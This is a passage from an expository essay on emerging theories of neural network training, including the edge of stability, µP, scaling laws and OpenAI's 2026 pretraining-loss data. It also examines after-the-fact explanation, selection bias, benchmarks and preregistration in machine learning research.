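where θ is the list of weights, S is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. Without the last term, this is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The last term is a penalty on curvature. Its strength is not a number that anyone has to fit, because it must be just large enough to hold S at 2/s. Setting the rate of change of S to zero gives

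σ² = −2(∇S·∇L) / |∇S|²

so the theory predicts how wide the oscillations will be as well as where the weights will go. These predictions matched experiments on realistic networks closely, for several training methods. The work also gives the learning rate a clearer meaning. It sets a ceiling on the sharpness as well as the speed of training.

This is the paper's best example of what its supporters want, because a measurement could have contradicted the theory and did not. But the result covers training in which every step uses the whole dataset. Large models compute each step from a small random sample, and researchers have extended the theory to that case only in special settings. Researchers also don't yet know how the curvature penalty affects what the finished network can do.

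### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Companies can't afford to try many learning rates on their largest models. They want to find the best one on a small model and reuse it on the large one, but with ordinary methods the best learning rate shifts as the network gets wider.

When Adam, a common training method, updates a unit that receives n activations of about size 1, it moves each weight by roughly the learning rate s, whatever the size of the weight's gradient. The moves are aligned, each pushing the unit's weighted sum in the same direction, so one step can change the sum by about n × s. With s = 0.01, the change is about 2.6 when n = 256 and about 82 when n = 8,192, which would erase whatever the unit had learned. To get the same change in the wider network, the engineer must divide the learning rate by 32. The starting weights need a different correction because they are random,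 so their contributions mostly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Adversarial attacks work because of the same difference between aligned and random changes.

Maximal update parameterisation, or µP, which Greg Yang and colleagues developed, applies this reasoning to every layer. It writes each setting as a constant multiplied by a power of the width, as in

s = s₀ × width^c

and works out which exponents c keep training sensible as the width goes to infinity. Apart from choices that make training explode or do nothing, there turn out to be only two kinds of outcome. Either the internal features stay frozen, as in the lazy regime, or they change as training proceeds. µP is the choice that lets them change. An engineer then tunes s₀ on a small model and keeps it for the large one. In tests on language models of various widths, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard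 method but stayed almost constant under µP.

In the Imbue interview, Jamie Simon compares this to building a small model of a bridge. The model is informative only if the engineer knows how stress and strength change with size, since an ant can carry many times its own weight and a person can't. He adds that companies used the technique heavily in the period of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that its ideas are now part of how people think about scaling up.

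But µP works better than its theory can explain. The theory describes what happens as width becomes infinite. It doesn't guarantee that the best learning rate at a width of 256 is already close to its infinite-width value, and the method is useful only if it is. Real networks are also narrow compared with their datasets, since their layers are thousands of units wide while large models train on trillions of tokens. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that a few statistics of the network settle quickly as width grows and roughly determine the best settings, which would partly explain why µP works at practical widths.

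### Whether different networks learn the same things

The last of the five lines of evidence is that different networks often work in similar ways inside. If they didn't, a general theory would have little to describe. Image generators with quite different designs produce nearly identical pictures when started from the same random noise. Researchers have also found similar representations, meaning the patterns of activations that inputs produce, in networks with different starting weights, designs and even kinds of data. As language models improve, their representations seem to grow more like those of vision models. Some researchers infer that all good networks are converging on one shared representation of the world.

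Simon and colleagues report the trend but add that, according to work by Gröger and colleagues in 2026, the apparent convergence depends crucially on the measure of similarity. For example, a researcher could show 100 inputs to two networks and, for each network, make a table of the cosines between every pair of activation lists. The researcher could then score how well the tables agree by multiplying matching entries, adding up the products and dividing by the overall sizes of the tables, so that identical tables score 1. If the activations in both networks are random and unrelated, the score is about 0.5 with 100 activations per input and about 0.99 with 10,000. The score rises because any two random lists are nearly perpendicular in a wide network, so both tables contain ones on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and values near zero elsewhere. A researcher who used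 this score on wider and wider models would therefore see apparent convergence even if their activations were unrelated.

The proper baseline is therefore the score that unrelated networks would get by chance. The evidence from image generators is stronger because it comes from comparing the finished pictures, which requires no measure of internal similarity. It shows that different designs can learn the same function from the same data. It is harder to establish whether they compute that function in the same way, and Simon and colleagues leave the extent of the convergence as an open problem.

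### An intuition made of measured quantities

When a training run is unstable, an engineer who knows these results compares the sharpness with 2/s instead of picturing a landscape with valleys. Before widening a network, the engineer considers how much one training step will change each unit's input. Simon and colleagues liken this approach to using the Reynolds number, which engineers calculate from a fluid's speed, density and viscosity and the diameter of the pipe. They use it to predict whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent, although nobody can calculate the turbulent flow itself in detail.

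Such quantities also reduce the number of things to think about. The batch size is the number of examples used to compute each step. If an engineer doubles both the batch size and the learning rate and takes half as many steps, the path of training often stays nearly the same. The engineer can then think about the ratio of the two settings instead of each one separately, which helps because people can relate only about four variables at once. Unlike a mental picture, the rule also gives a number that engineers can check against a training run. For methods like Adam, however, theory suggests that the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size.

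The main risk is in choosing which quantity to plot. As Simon and colleagues point out, most aggregate quantities follow no simple law, or don't appear to until somebody plots them against the right variable. A researcher who tries fifty plots will probably find one that looks like a straight line. The examples above are convincing because other people later found the same regularities in networks that weren't used in the original discovery.

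### Three objections

Researchers have sought a theory of neural networks for decades, but practice is far ahead of theory. Josh Albrecht, Imbue's chief technology officer, raises this with Simon in the Imbue interview, saying that many practitioners regard theory as "kind of useless or pointless". Simon replies that more things should count as theory. Large companies employ whole teams to measure how each setting must change as models grow, and when a measurement gives a clean exponent, a theorist can often find the reason for it. He also says that training methods have now settled enough for experiments on large models to be reproducible. The paper adds that steam engines came before thermodynamics. Simon's reply is reasonable, but it is persuasive partly because it broadens the definition of theory. A measured exponent is useful for prediction, but it explains nothing until a theorist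 finds the reason for it.

Another objection is that the models theorists can solve are nothing like a language model. Simon and colleagues concede much of this. Lazy networks, which have the neatest mathematics, do not learn features, so the theory overestimates how much data a real network needs. Newer models that do learn features each capture one part of the process, and nobody has unified them. In defence, Simon and colleagues cite the hydrogen atom, which physicists solved exactly and then used as a guide to atoms they could not solve. Experiments have to show, case by case, whether a deep linear network is as good a guide as hydrogen. The record so far is fairly good, since deep linear networks also show saddle points, the edge of stability and a tendency to learn simple patterns first.

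The objection that seems to me hardest to answer concerns behaviour.

A law that predicts a network's loss may not show what the network can do or why it gives a particular answer. The paper accepts that learning mechanics will be "too low-level" to answer questions about meaning, and leaves those to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the internal parts that produce a network's behaviour. Simon argued in the Imbue interview that a science needs both levels, because explaining why neurons fire requires atomic physics even though nobody could explain thought from quantum physics alone.

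Even a law that predicted pretraining loss perfectly would miss some of the gains in capability already seen in commercial models. Companies first pretrain a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that when pretraining loss stays the same, the capability of reasoning models with public weights still rises about half as fast as it does among the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent.

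### The pretraining records of November 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI released the kind of data that outsiders can use to test the laws. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that companies should track progress by log-perplexity, another name for a language model's loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. The model reads the start of a text and assigns a probability to the token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens. For a single token, a probability of 0.4 gives 0.92 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69.

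OpenAI published this figure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token grew by 2 per cent a year before the change and by 17 per cent a year after it.

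A power law suggests the opposite. If a company multiplies its computation by the same factor every year, its loss should fall by the same percentage each year, so the yearly improvements should get smaller as the loss shrinks. With the invented exponent of 0.05 and a loss of about 0.9, reducing the loss by 0.022 in a year takes 1.6 times as much computation, while reducing it by 0.156 takes about 45 times as much.

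This would contradict the scaling laws if OpenAI had kept its recipe the same, but the chart doesn't show whether it did. The chart plots loss against date, while a test of the law requires plotting loss against training computation, which Raschka says he would like to see. Better methods have been shifting that whole curve for years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months.

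In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw offers a mundane explanation for the sudden change, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power almost at once. This fits the record described in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), in which pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and improved from GPT-5.3 onwards. But the explanation was made after the fact, as gw half admits by offering it as the hypothesis to beat and not as established fact. It does predict that the rapid fall in loss should slow once the backlog runs out.

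Part of the change might come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the average per token. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though the blog's author doubts it. The choice of test material also matters, because a company that put more code into its training data would improve its score on code more than on other text.

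Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a calculation that could separate the effect of a new recipe from that of a larger budget. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It then uses the old scaling curve to estimate how much computation the 2025 recipe would have needed to match the newer model's loss. If the answer is 10^26, the new recipe is about three times as efficient. To test the scaling law, the company would also train a series of small and large models on each recipe. Two straight lines, one below the other, would mean that the law still held and the recipe had improved. A bend in either line would count against the law. OpenAI may well have run such a series, but the published chart does not contain one.

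Davidson points out that some improvements help more at larger scales, which complicates forecasting from small models. A method might save 10 per cent of the computation in a small run and 75 per cent in a large one, so small experiments would understate its benefit.

The November records therefore don't break the scaling laws, because the laws assume a fixed recipe and the recipe changed. The records do show that the laws can't predict much about the pace of the field. A company can use a scaling law to predict what its present recipe will achieve with more computation, but not when the next recipe will appear. If researchers explain every surprise as a change of recipe, however, no observation could refute the laws. Researchers can avoid this by writing the recipe down and publishing the predicted loss before the large run begins.

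## The dispute over explaining results after they are found

Few machine learning papers contain a prediction written down before the experiment, and researchers usually explain a result after they find it. In *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019) describe a common routine that they call "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent. Several graduate students start from an existing network and measure its score. They then change the number of layers, the learning rate or anything else they can adjust, without a hypothesis about which change should help. When one change helps a little, they try more of the same kind. They stop once the score is good enough to publish, and only then try to explain why the design works.

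When the students write the paper, they reverse the order. They open with the reason, derive the design from it, and present the experiments as a successful test. They leave out the designs that failed. Since 1998, psychologists have called this HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known". The term covers both presenting a hypothesis formed after the experiment as if it had come first and dropping one that the experiment contradicted.

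In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues compare errors in machine learning with those behind psychology's replication crisis, in which many published findings did not hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. An analyst who chooses how to process the data after seeing the outcome of each option can bias the conclusion without lying or noticing anything improper.

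### How much selection can add to a score

Suppose a team tries 20 variants of a network, and none of them has any real effect. Each variant's score still differs from the baseline's, because the random seed differs. Say this luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. A team that runs one variant should expect no gain. A team that runs 20 and keeps the best should expect

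0.3 × 1.87 ≈ 0.56 points

where 1.87 is the average size of the largest of 20 draws from a standard bell curve. If the team then reruns the winner on fresh seeds, the gain vanishes on average, because luck in one run doesn't carry over to the next.

A single useless variant beats the baseline by half a point or more about 5 per cent of the time. With 20 useless variants, at least one does so about 62 per cent of the time. Choosing the variant with the highest score can also miss a real improvement. If one variant adds 0.3 points and the other 19 add nothing, the good one scores highest only about 23 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, the team writes an explanation for a variant that does nothing.

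The same arithmetic applies to a whole field. If 20 laboratories each try one useless idea only once, and only the laboratory with the best score publishes, its paper will report a gain of about 0.56 points.

The figure of 0.3 is invented, but many published gains are small enough for luck to matter. Gencoglu and colleagues cite Reimers and Gurevych's finding that changing only the random seed could produce statistically significant differences in the scores of leading methods. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of Kaggle competitions, in several of which the winner's lead was smaller than the noise in the evaluation. Selection can't account for a gain of five points when the noise is 0.3. Such a gain is real, but the explanation for it may still be wrong, because an author can also think of 20 explanations and keep the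 one that fits best, without using computing time or leaving a record.

### Alchemy

The best-known complaint came in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht had won an award for an older paper, and in the acceptance talk Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they say they used the word for a method that produces practical results, and didn't mean it as an insult or a demand for more theorems, though people heard it as both. They wanted researchers to run controlled experiments like those in physics, without asking anyone to invent more slowly. They complained that "experiment" had come to mean beating a benchmark or trying things until something works.

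Rahimi and Recht's most interesting argument is that the way people choose networks may explain part of gradient descent's apparent advantage in finding solutions that work on new data. Many researchers had come to attribute this advantage to the algorithm itself. But engineers adjust a network's design until gradient descent, or a related method, can train it. The designs they keep are therefore the ones that suit gradient descent, and a faster training method may do worse on them for that reason alone.

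The talk itself included an explanation that failed when a colleague checked it. One of its examples of fragile training was a network that stopped learning after a change in how the software rounded numbers. The colleague found that the new rounding had changed a setting in Adam, the training method in use, from its normal 0.999 to 1, which made the program divide by zero. Rahimi and Recht published the correction and called it a software bug. When another colleague objected that a different example was unrealistically extreme, Rahimi and Recht reran it with the extreme quantity cut from 10^20 to 10^5 and got similar behaviour.

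### Speculation in the place of explanation

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, accept that new research needs hunches, but they object when a paper presents a hunch as a finding, because later papers then repeat it as fact. Their best-known example is the original explanation of batch normalisation, a widely used training technique, which other researchers have since tested. They also give an example from their own work, in which Steinhardt had written that high dimensionality gives an attacker more room to construct attacks on a classifier, without testing the effect of dimension experimentally. The claim sounds like a consequence of high-dimensional geometry, but the experiments of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues on image size show that such a consequence is hard to establish.

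Critics of after-the-fact explanations still want authors to share their hunches. For example, the paper that introduced dropout, a method that switches off random units during training, compares it at length with sexual reproduction. But the comparison is in a section headed "Motivation", where readers are unlikely to mistake it for a result.

Mathematics can make a weak explanation look strong. The paper that introduced Adam includes a proof that the method converges on convex (bowl-shaped) problems. Lipton and Steinhardt consider the proof perhaps unnecessary, since training a neural network is not a convex problem. Researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Adam worked anyway, so the proof can't explain its success.

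Herrmann and colleagues say that most comparisons of methods appear in papers that introduce a new method, and that these comparisons usually favour it. Researchers who introduce a method know it better than its rivals, and they choose the datasets. In a study of methods for predicting survival, any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank depending on the datasets, the measure of success and the way of combining results. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the research in such papers is exploratory but looks confirmatory. They add that nobody knows how much published research would fail to replicate. They give many examples of failures, but they went looking for them, so the examples can't show how common failures are.

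### Prime numbers that fit two famous curves

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) took two phenomena that many researchers have tried to explain, made up an absurd explanation on purpose, and showed that it fitted the data.

Double descent is one such result. Textbooks say that a model's error on new data first falls as the model gets more adjustable numbers, because it can capture more of the pattern, and then rises, because it starts to memorise noise. In double descent, the error rises as expected but then falls again as the model keeps growing. Curve fitting gives a rough idea of how this can happen. With ten noisy data points and ten coefficients, only one polynomial passes through every point, and it may swing wildly between them. With 1,000 coefficients, infinitely many polynomials pass through all ten points,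 and a fitting method that keeps the coefficients small can produce one that swings less.

The other is grokking. For instance, a network learning to add hours on a clock from part of the addition table soon gets every training example right but does badly on the rest of the table. If training continues long after that, its accuracy on the rest suddenly rises to nearly 100 per cent. Some of the suddenness comes from measuring accuracy, which counts only whether the right answer has the highest score and so can jump when the scores have been improving gradually. Plots of the loss show a less sudden change.

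Jeffares and van der Schaar took one example each of double descent and grokking from recent research. They rounded every weight to a whole number and counted how many were prime. In both examples, the count tracked the network's performance on new data, although it did not use the test answers. They then supplied a theory to fit this finding, in which hidden arithmetic symmetries in the training data make training favour prime weights, and called the result a unified theory of double descent and grokking.

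The count probably fits because it tracks the size of the weights. A weight has to round to at least 2 before it can be prime, so a network with more large weights usually has more primes, and the weights often grow or shrink when a network starts to do well on new data. In a network whose units replace negative sums with zero, multiplying all the weights coming into one unit by ten and dividing all those going out of it by ten leaves the outputs exactly the same. But a weight of 0.3 becomes 3, and the number of primes changes, so the primes can't be what makes the network perform well. The same test would count against a more respectable theory based only on the raw size of the weights.

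Jeffares and van der Schaar call such accounts narrow ad hoc hypotheses and contrast them with broad explanatory theories, which make claims about networks in general and can therefore be proven wrong in other settings. Even a complete and true description can lack this breadth. For example, someone could write down every multiplication in a network and predict its output exactly without learning anything useful for building the next one.

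The demonstration proves that it is easy to fit two curves closely, but it doesn't show how many published explanations are as empty as this one. There is reason to worry, since so many people have worked on the same few curves. At the 2024 NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) conference, 149 papers in the main programme mentioned double descent, grokking or one other popular puzzle. Jeffares and van der Schaar also doubt that the phenomena matter much in practice. Double descent tends to disappear when engineers take the usual precautions against memorising, and grokking appears mainly on small artificial datasets. But they think both have been useful as tests of general theories. Double descent, for example, led researchers to reconsider the textbook account of model size.

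### Inventions that came before their theory

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, answered Rahimi within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison with alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argues that in the history of technology, the invention has almost always come before the theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He says this happens because theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only after it has become important in practice.

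LeCun also thinks that the demand for understanding has already done harm. Neural networks had no guarantee that training would reach a good solution, and for more than ten years most of the field dropped them for methods that had one, despite evidence that the networks worked well. He compares this to looking for lost keys under the street light because the light is better there. He adds that criticising engineers for lacking a theory is like blaming James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot, who later founded its theory.

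The story of the lost decade is good evidence against rejecting a method because nobody can explain it, but weaker evidence against testing explanations. Researchers abandoned neural networks partly because they believed, without testing it, that training would get stuck in poor local minima. An experiment of the kind Rahimi wanted might have corrected that belief sooner.

LeCun's list of inventions has a selection problem, since he picked technologies that worked. It leaves out failed practices such as bloodletting, which doctors used for centuries with equal confidence and no adequate theory. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, quoted in VentureBeat, raises another objection. He says that engineering of this sort historically rested on natural science, whereas deep learning started from a metaphor about neurons and not from a clear understanding of intelligence. On the other side, Quanta Magazine (2021)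 defends tinkering as a way to arrive at theory and notes that historians now regard alchemy as a useful, perhaps necessary, forerunner of chemistry.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical work matters, that it speeds the field up, and that some people have a rare skill for building intuitions and making systems work. But he complained that they can't pass this skill on. Newcomers see only whole models that somehow work, so he asked the experts for simple experiments and theorems that others could learn from. By this point he and LeCun disagreed more about manners than about how to do research, since Rahimi never asked anyone to stop building things they could not explain. LeCun also never claimed that an untested explanation was as good as a tested one.

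### Benchmarks and divine benevolence

The best reason to tolerate loose explanations in machine learning is that researchers constantly measure how well their methods work. Bloodletting, by contrast, lasted because nobody counted how many patients recovered with it and without it. In a typical machine learning benchmark, an organiser publishes a dataset for training, keeps the answers to a separate test set secret, and scores the predictions that teams send in. The score depends only on those predictions, whether or not a team's theory about its network is any good.

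Noam Shazeer's paper *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) shows how well this can work. The Transformer is the design behind most language models. One part of each standard layer consists of the usual weighted sums, each followed by a simple rule. Shazeer replaced this with a gated version,

y = σ(xW₁) ⊗ xW₂

where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are two tables of weights, σ is the simple rule and ⊗ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The first list acts as a gate. Where an entry of it is zero, the matching entry of the second list has no effect, and where it is large, the second list's entry counts for more. Gating thus builds an interaction directly into the layer.

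The gated versions predicted text better and scored higher on many language tests. Shazeer didn't offer a reason, and wrote in the paper's conclusion, "We attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), by a larger team that included Shazeer, tested the gated layers again, along with many other proposed changes to the Transformer, in one setting. The standard model finished with a loss of 1.865, and three gated versions of the same size finished at 1.834, 1.832 and 1.807. The best gated version's typical probability for the correct token was about 6 per cent higher than the standard model's. This difference is unlikely to be luck, because early in training the same two models were 0.073 apart, while repeated runs of either varied by no more than about 0.01. Two alternatives to the usual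 simple rule, ELU and SeLU, did worse than the standard model, at 1.942 and 1.967. SeLU was originally published with a long mathematical derivation to justify it, though for a different kind of network.

By 2024 one of Shazeer's variants, SwiGLU, had become the most widely used in recent language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), which looks for an explanation in how gating affects training, says the theoretical reasons such variants work well remain poorly understood. Engineers have therefore benefited for six years from a method that came with no explanation. An invented explanation would not have improved its performance and might have led other people to pursue the wrong idea.

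Benchmarks have a weakness too, because the organiser's choice of question can determine how well a model appears to perform. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be right almost 100 per cent of the time, because hardly any posts do. A model trained on the same data to predict the number of shares accounts for only about 35 per cent of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the first as a success.

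Researchers also reuse a test set until their designs fit it. Recht and others built a new test set for a popular image benchmark and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 15 per cent, which Gencoglu and colleagues take as a sign of reuse. But Gencoglu and colleagues also cite a later study of the larger ImageNet benchmark, which suggests that accuracy may have fallen because the new images were slightly harder, so their evidence, like the evidence they criticise, has more than one possible explanation.

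Success on a benchmark may not carry over to practice either. Karl and colleagues describe a review of machine learning models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course. The reviewers identified 2,212 studies, examined the 62 most promising in detail, and found none of the models suitable for clinical use.

### Reliable performance without understanding

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of rigour, which clears up much of the confusion in this dispute. Operational rigour means building systems that reliably meet a standard of performance. Epistemic rigour means establishing knowledge, so that results can be reproduced, predicted and explained. LeCun was mainly defending operational rigour, while Rahimi was asking for more epistemic rigour.

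Aircraft designers have both theory and tests, and they use the tests to check that an aeroplane behaves as the theory predicts. In deep learning, Nguyen argues, testing takes the place of theory. It can do so because a benchmark score both measures how good a system is and gives engineers something to optimise. Medicine has no equivalent, since doctors can't try 1,000 variants of a treatment on patients overnight. Nguyen doesn't think this reliance on testing is permanent. Earlier AI programs that followed explicit rules were easy to understand, but they failed outside narrow settings.

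A benchmark covers only the situations its creators included. Nguyen mentions image classifiers that recognised cows much better on grass than on a beach, because they had learned to use the background. A test set full of cows in fields would not have revealed this, but someone who understood that the classifiers relied on the background could have predicted the failure. Nguyen expects this limit to make benchmarks less useful for alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intended, because alignment also concerns what a system must never do.

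Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, proposes a way to test explanations. A researcher states an idea about how networks work and where it should apply, then derives a signature, which is a pattern that should appear in a real network if the idea is right. The researcher then designs an experiment to look for that pattern rather than a high score. One of the paper's examples is the theory of infinitely wide networks in the lazy regime, where the weights barely move during training. If the theory describes real networks, a wide network's predictions should closely follow a simplified linear model early in training. The match should improve with width and fade as the weights move further. Other researchers ran this experiment on image classifiers and found that the predictions did match early in training.

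This scheme would have required the prime-number theory to predict a pattern in some new network, where it would probably have failed. The scheme also makes small experiments respectable, so a researcher without a large computing budget can contribute. But Diaz-Rodriguez accepts coarse patterns, such as "usually increasing", and allows some exceptions, so a researcher who chooses the signature after looking at the data can still find one that fits. The scheme works only if the researcher chooses the signature first, and a reader of the finished paper can't easily tell whether that happened.

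### Remedies and their costs

With preregistration, readers can see which choices researchers made before they had results. Hofman and colleagues adapted it to machine learning by having researchers register twice. Before any training, they write down the question, the outcome to predict, the division of the data, the measure of success and the baselines. They can check the data for missing values and similar problems beforehand, but they cannot examine how the inputs relate to the outcome. They register again after choosing a model and before testing it.

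Trials of preregistration have been modestly encouraging. Hofman and colleagues asked working machine learning researchers to use the template on an example problem, then interviewed them. Several might have reported biased estimates of their model's performance if they had not followed the protocol, and participants saw important strengths in the approach. This was a small, qualitative study of an exercise, so it doesn't show how much preregistration would change the published literature. NeurIPS also hosted a workshop on preregistration, but Karl and colleagues say the practice has not caught on because the field moves fast and researchers need to change plans as they go. Researchers do need that freedom in exploratory work, but nobody has to preregister such work.

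Repeating runs with several seeds takes more computing time, depending on the design. If the team with 20 useless variants runs each of them five times, the noise in each average falls to 0.13 points, but this takes 100 runs and the best variant still shows an apparent gain of about 0.25. A plan with fewer runs is to run each variant once, pick the winner, and then run the winner and the baseline five more times each on fresh seeds. This takes 30 runs, and the final comparison uses only the fresh ones, so it involves no selection. Its standard error is about 0.19 points, small enough to detect a real gain of half a point most of the time but not one of 0.1. For the largest language models, even one repeat takes too much computing time, so their makers have to rely on smaller models or on gains far larger than the noise.

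A fair baseline needs as much tuning as the new method. If a team tries 20 settings for its own method and one for the old method, it gives itself the same head start of 0.56 points from luck alone, plus any real gain from the tuning. Trying 20 settings for each method cancels the luck on average. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a study by Melis and others, who tuned a language model design from 1997 as carefully as its successors and found that it beat them. Researchers had credited the newer designs with gains that came from tuning. Equal tuning can double a team's computing bill and will probably leave it with a smaller gain to report. Herrmann and colleagues therefore want neutral comparisons by people who have no method to promote, though journals and conferences seldom welcome these as original work.

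An ablation removes one part of a method to see what the part contributes. It can show that only one of five advertised improvements matters, but it can mislead researchers when parts interact. Suppose a network scores 90 with parts A and B, 90 with either one alone and 80 with neither. A researcher who removes one part at a time will see no change and conclude that both are useless, even though removing both lowers the score by ten points. Testing every combination would reveal this, but ten parts have 1,024 combinations. Lipton and Steinhardt recommend ablations while warning that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method.

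Only publishing failures can correct selection between laboratories, because no single laboratory can see that selection. Karl and colleagues compare the present system to a learning algorithm that never receives negative feedback, so different groups keep running into the same dead ends. But a failure is harder to interpret than a success, since a good idea may have failed because it was badly programmed. Readers would also have more papers to get through, in a field that was already producing over 4,000 a month in 2023.

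Gencoglu and colleagues propose that reviewers judge the hypothesis and the design before anyone runs the experiment, and that the journal publish the result whatever it is. Authors would then have little reason to HARK, but Gencoglu and colleagues admit that good reviewers are too scarce for this to become universal. Adding statistical tests to existing papers would be easier, but Herrmann and colleagues warn that a test can't repair a biased comparison, and that routine misuse of such tests was a major cause of psychology's troubles.

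Machine learning can adopt these remedies more easily than psychology can, because its experiments cost less and need no human subjects, and a second group can often repeat one by running the same code.

### When a machine runs the experiments

AI systems can now propose variants, run them and write up the winner. Earlier programs for automated machine learning also proposed and ran variants, and their history suggests how explanations of the winner can go wrong. Gencoglu and colleagues describe programs that used elaborate strategies to search for better network designs. When other researchers compared several leading strategies with random choice, the strategies did no better. The programs had found good designs, but their inventors credited the search strategy when much of the success came from trying many designs in a favourable search space. The programs' complexity also made it hard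 to work out which part of a design mattered, and many papers included no ablations.

Automation makes the selection problem worse, though the gain from luck grows slowly with the number of variants tried. With noise of 0.3 points, the best of 20 useless variants gains 0.56 points on average, the best of 1,000 gains 0.97 and the best of 10,000 gains 1.16. The greater danger is that readers don't know how many variants there were. Suppose a paper reports a gain of 1.0 point. If the system tried one useless variant, luck would produce a gain that large about once in 2,300 attempts, so a reader should take the result seriously. If it tried 1,000, at least one would gain that much about 35 per cent of the time. A language model can also write a plausible reason for whichever variant won in seconds, so the fluency of an explanation is even weaker evidence of its truth than before.

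The same systems could make it much easier to correct for selection. They can record the seed, settings and score of every run, including failed variants that a student might forget. They can also record a time-stamped prediction before each run, which removes most of the labour that deters people from preregistration, and they can reserve fresh seeds for testing the winning variant and run the full test without stopping early. If a paper included such a log, readers could estimate how much of the gain was due to luck.

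This depends on who controls the log and what goes into it. A laboratory could delete an unsuccessful project and start a new log, or let the system see the test answers so often that the recorded scores no longer mean much. An outside organiser can prevent this overexposure by keeping the test set secret and counting every submission. Nobody outside the laboratory can easily prevent it from deleting projects unless it registers each one before the system starts work.

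## The case for understanding that need not fit in a human mind

A log of every run can show that a gain is real, but not why it occurred. Most explanations researchers offer are short and familiar enough for a person to hold in mind and reason with. Ordinary training lowers the loss whether or not people can understand the resulting network, so a network may have no accurate explanation of that kind. Some researchers are therefore looking for forms of understanding that would be useful even if no such explanation exists.

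### What understanding is for

Suppose a bank uses a network to decide who gets a loan. Its staff may want to predict what the network will do with applicants unlike those in the training data. They may want to intervene, for example to stop it from using postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity. They may have to justify their reliance on it to a regulator. A loan officer may want to understand the network well enough to think through an odd case without running it.

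People can predict what something will do, and justify relying on it, without being able to explain it. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. They could predict that it would bring down a fever and justify prescribing it by its record, but they could not explain why it also irritated the stomach. Vane found that aspirin blocks production of substances that both promote fever and protect the stomach lining.

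Philosophers disagree about whether reliable use amounts to understanding. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand a phenomenon only if they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. On this view, trained intuition is part of understanding, since one sign of intelligibility is that scientists can see roughly what the theory implies without an exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as flying molecules can see that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

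Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), also wants understanding that people can use, but doesn't require it to be strictly true. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but the error hardly matters at ordinary pressures. A simple account of a network could likewise give real understanding while leaving out most of the weights, as long as the omissions don't matter to the question at hand.

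Paul Humphreys is more willing to do without human understanding. In 2009 he defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its relevant elements, and as essentially opaque if that person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. He thought that theories of knowledge centred on human abilities alone were no longer adequate for science done by computer. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) adopt his definition and stress that opacity depends on what a person already knows and wants to find out, so the bank's network may be more opaque to the regulator than to the engineer.

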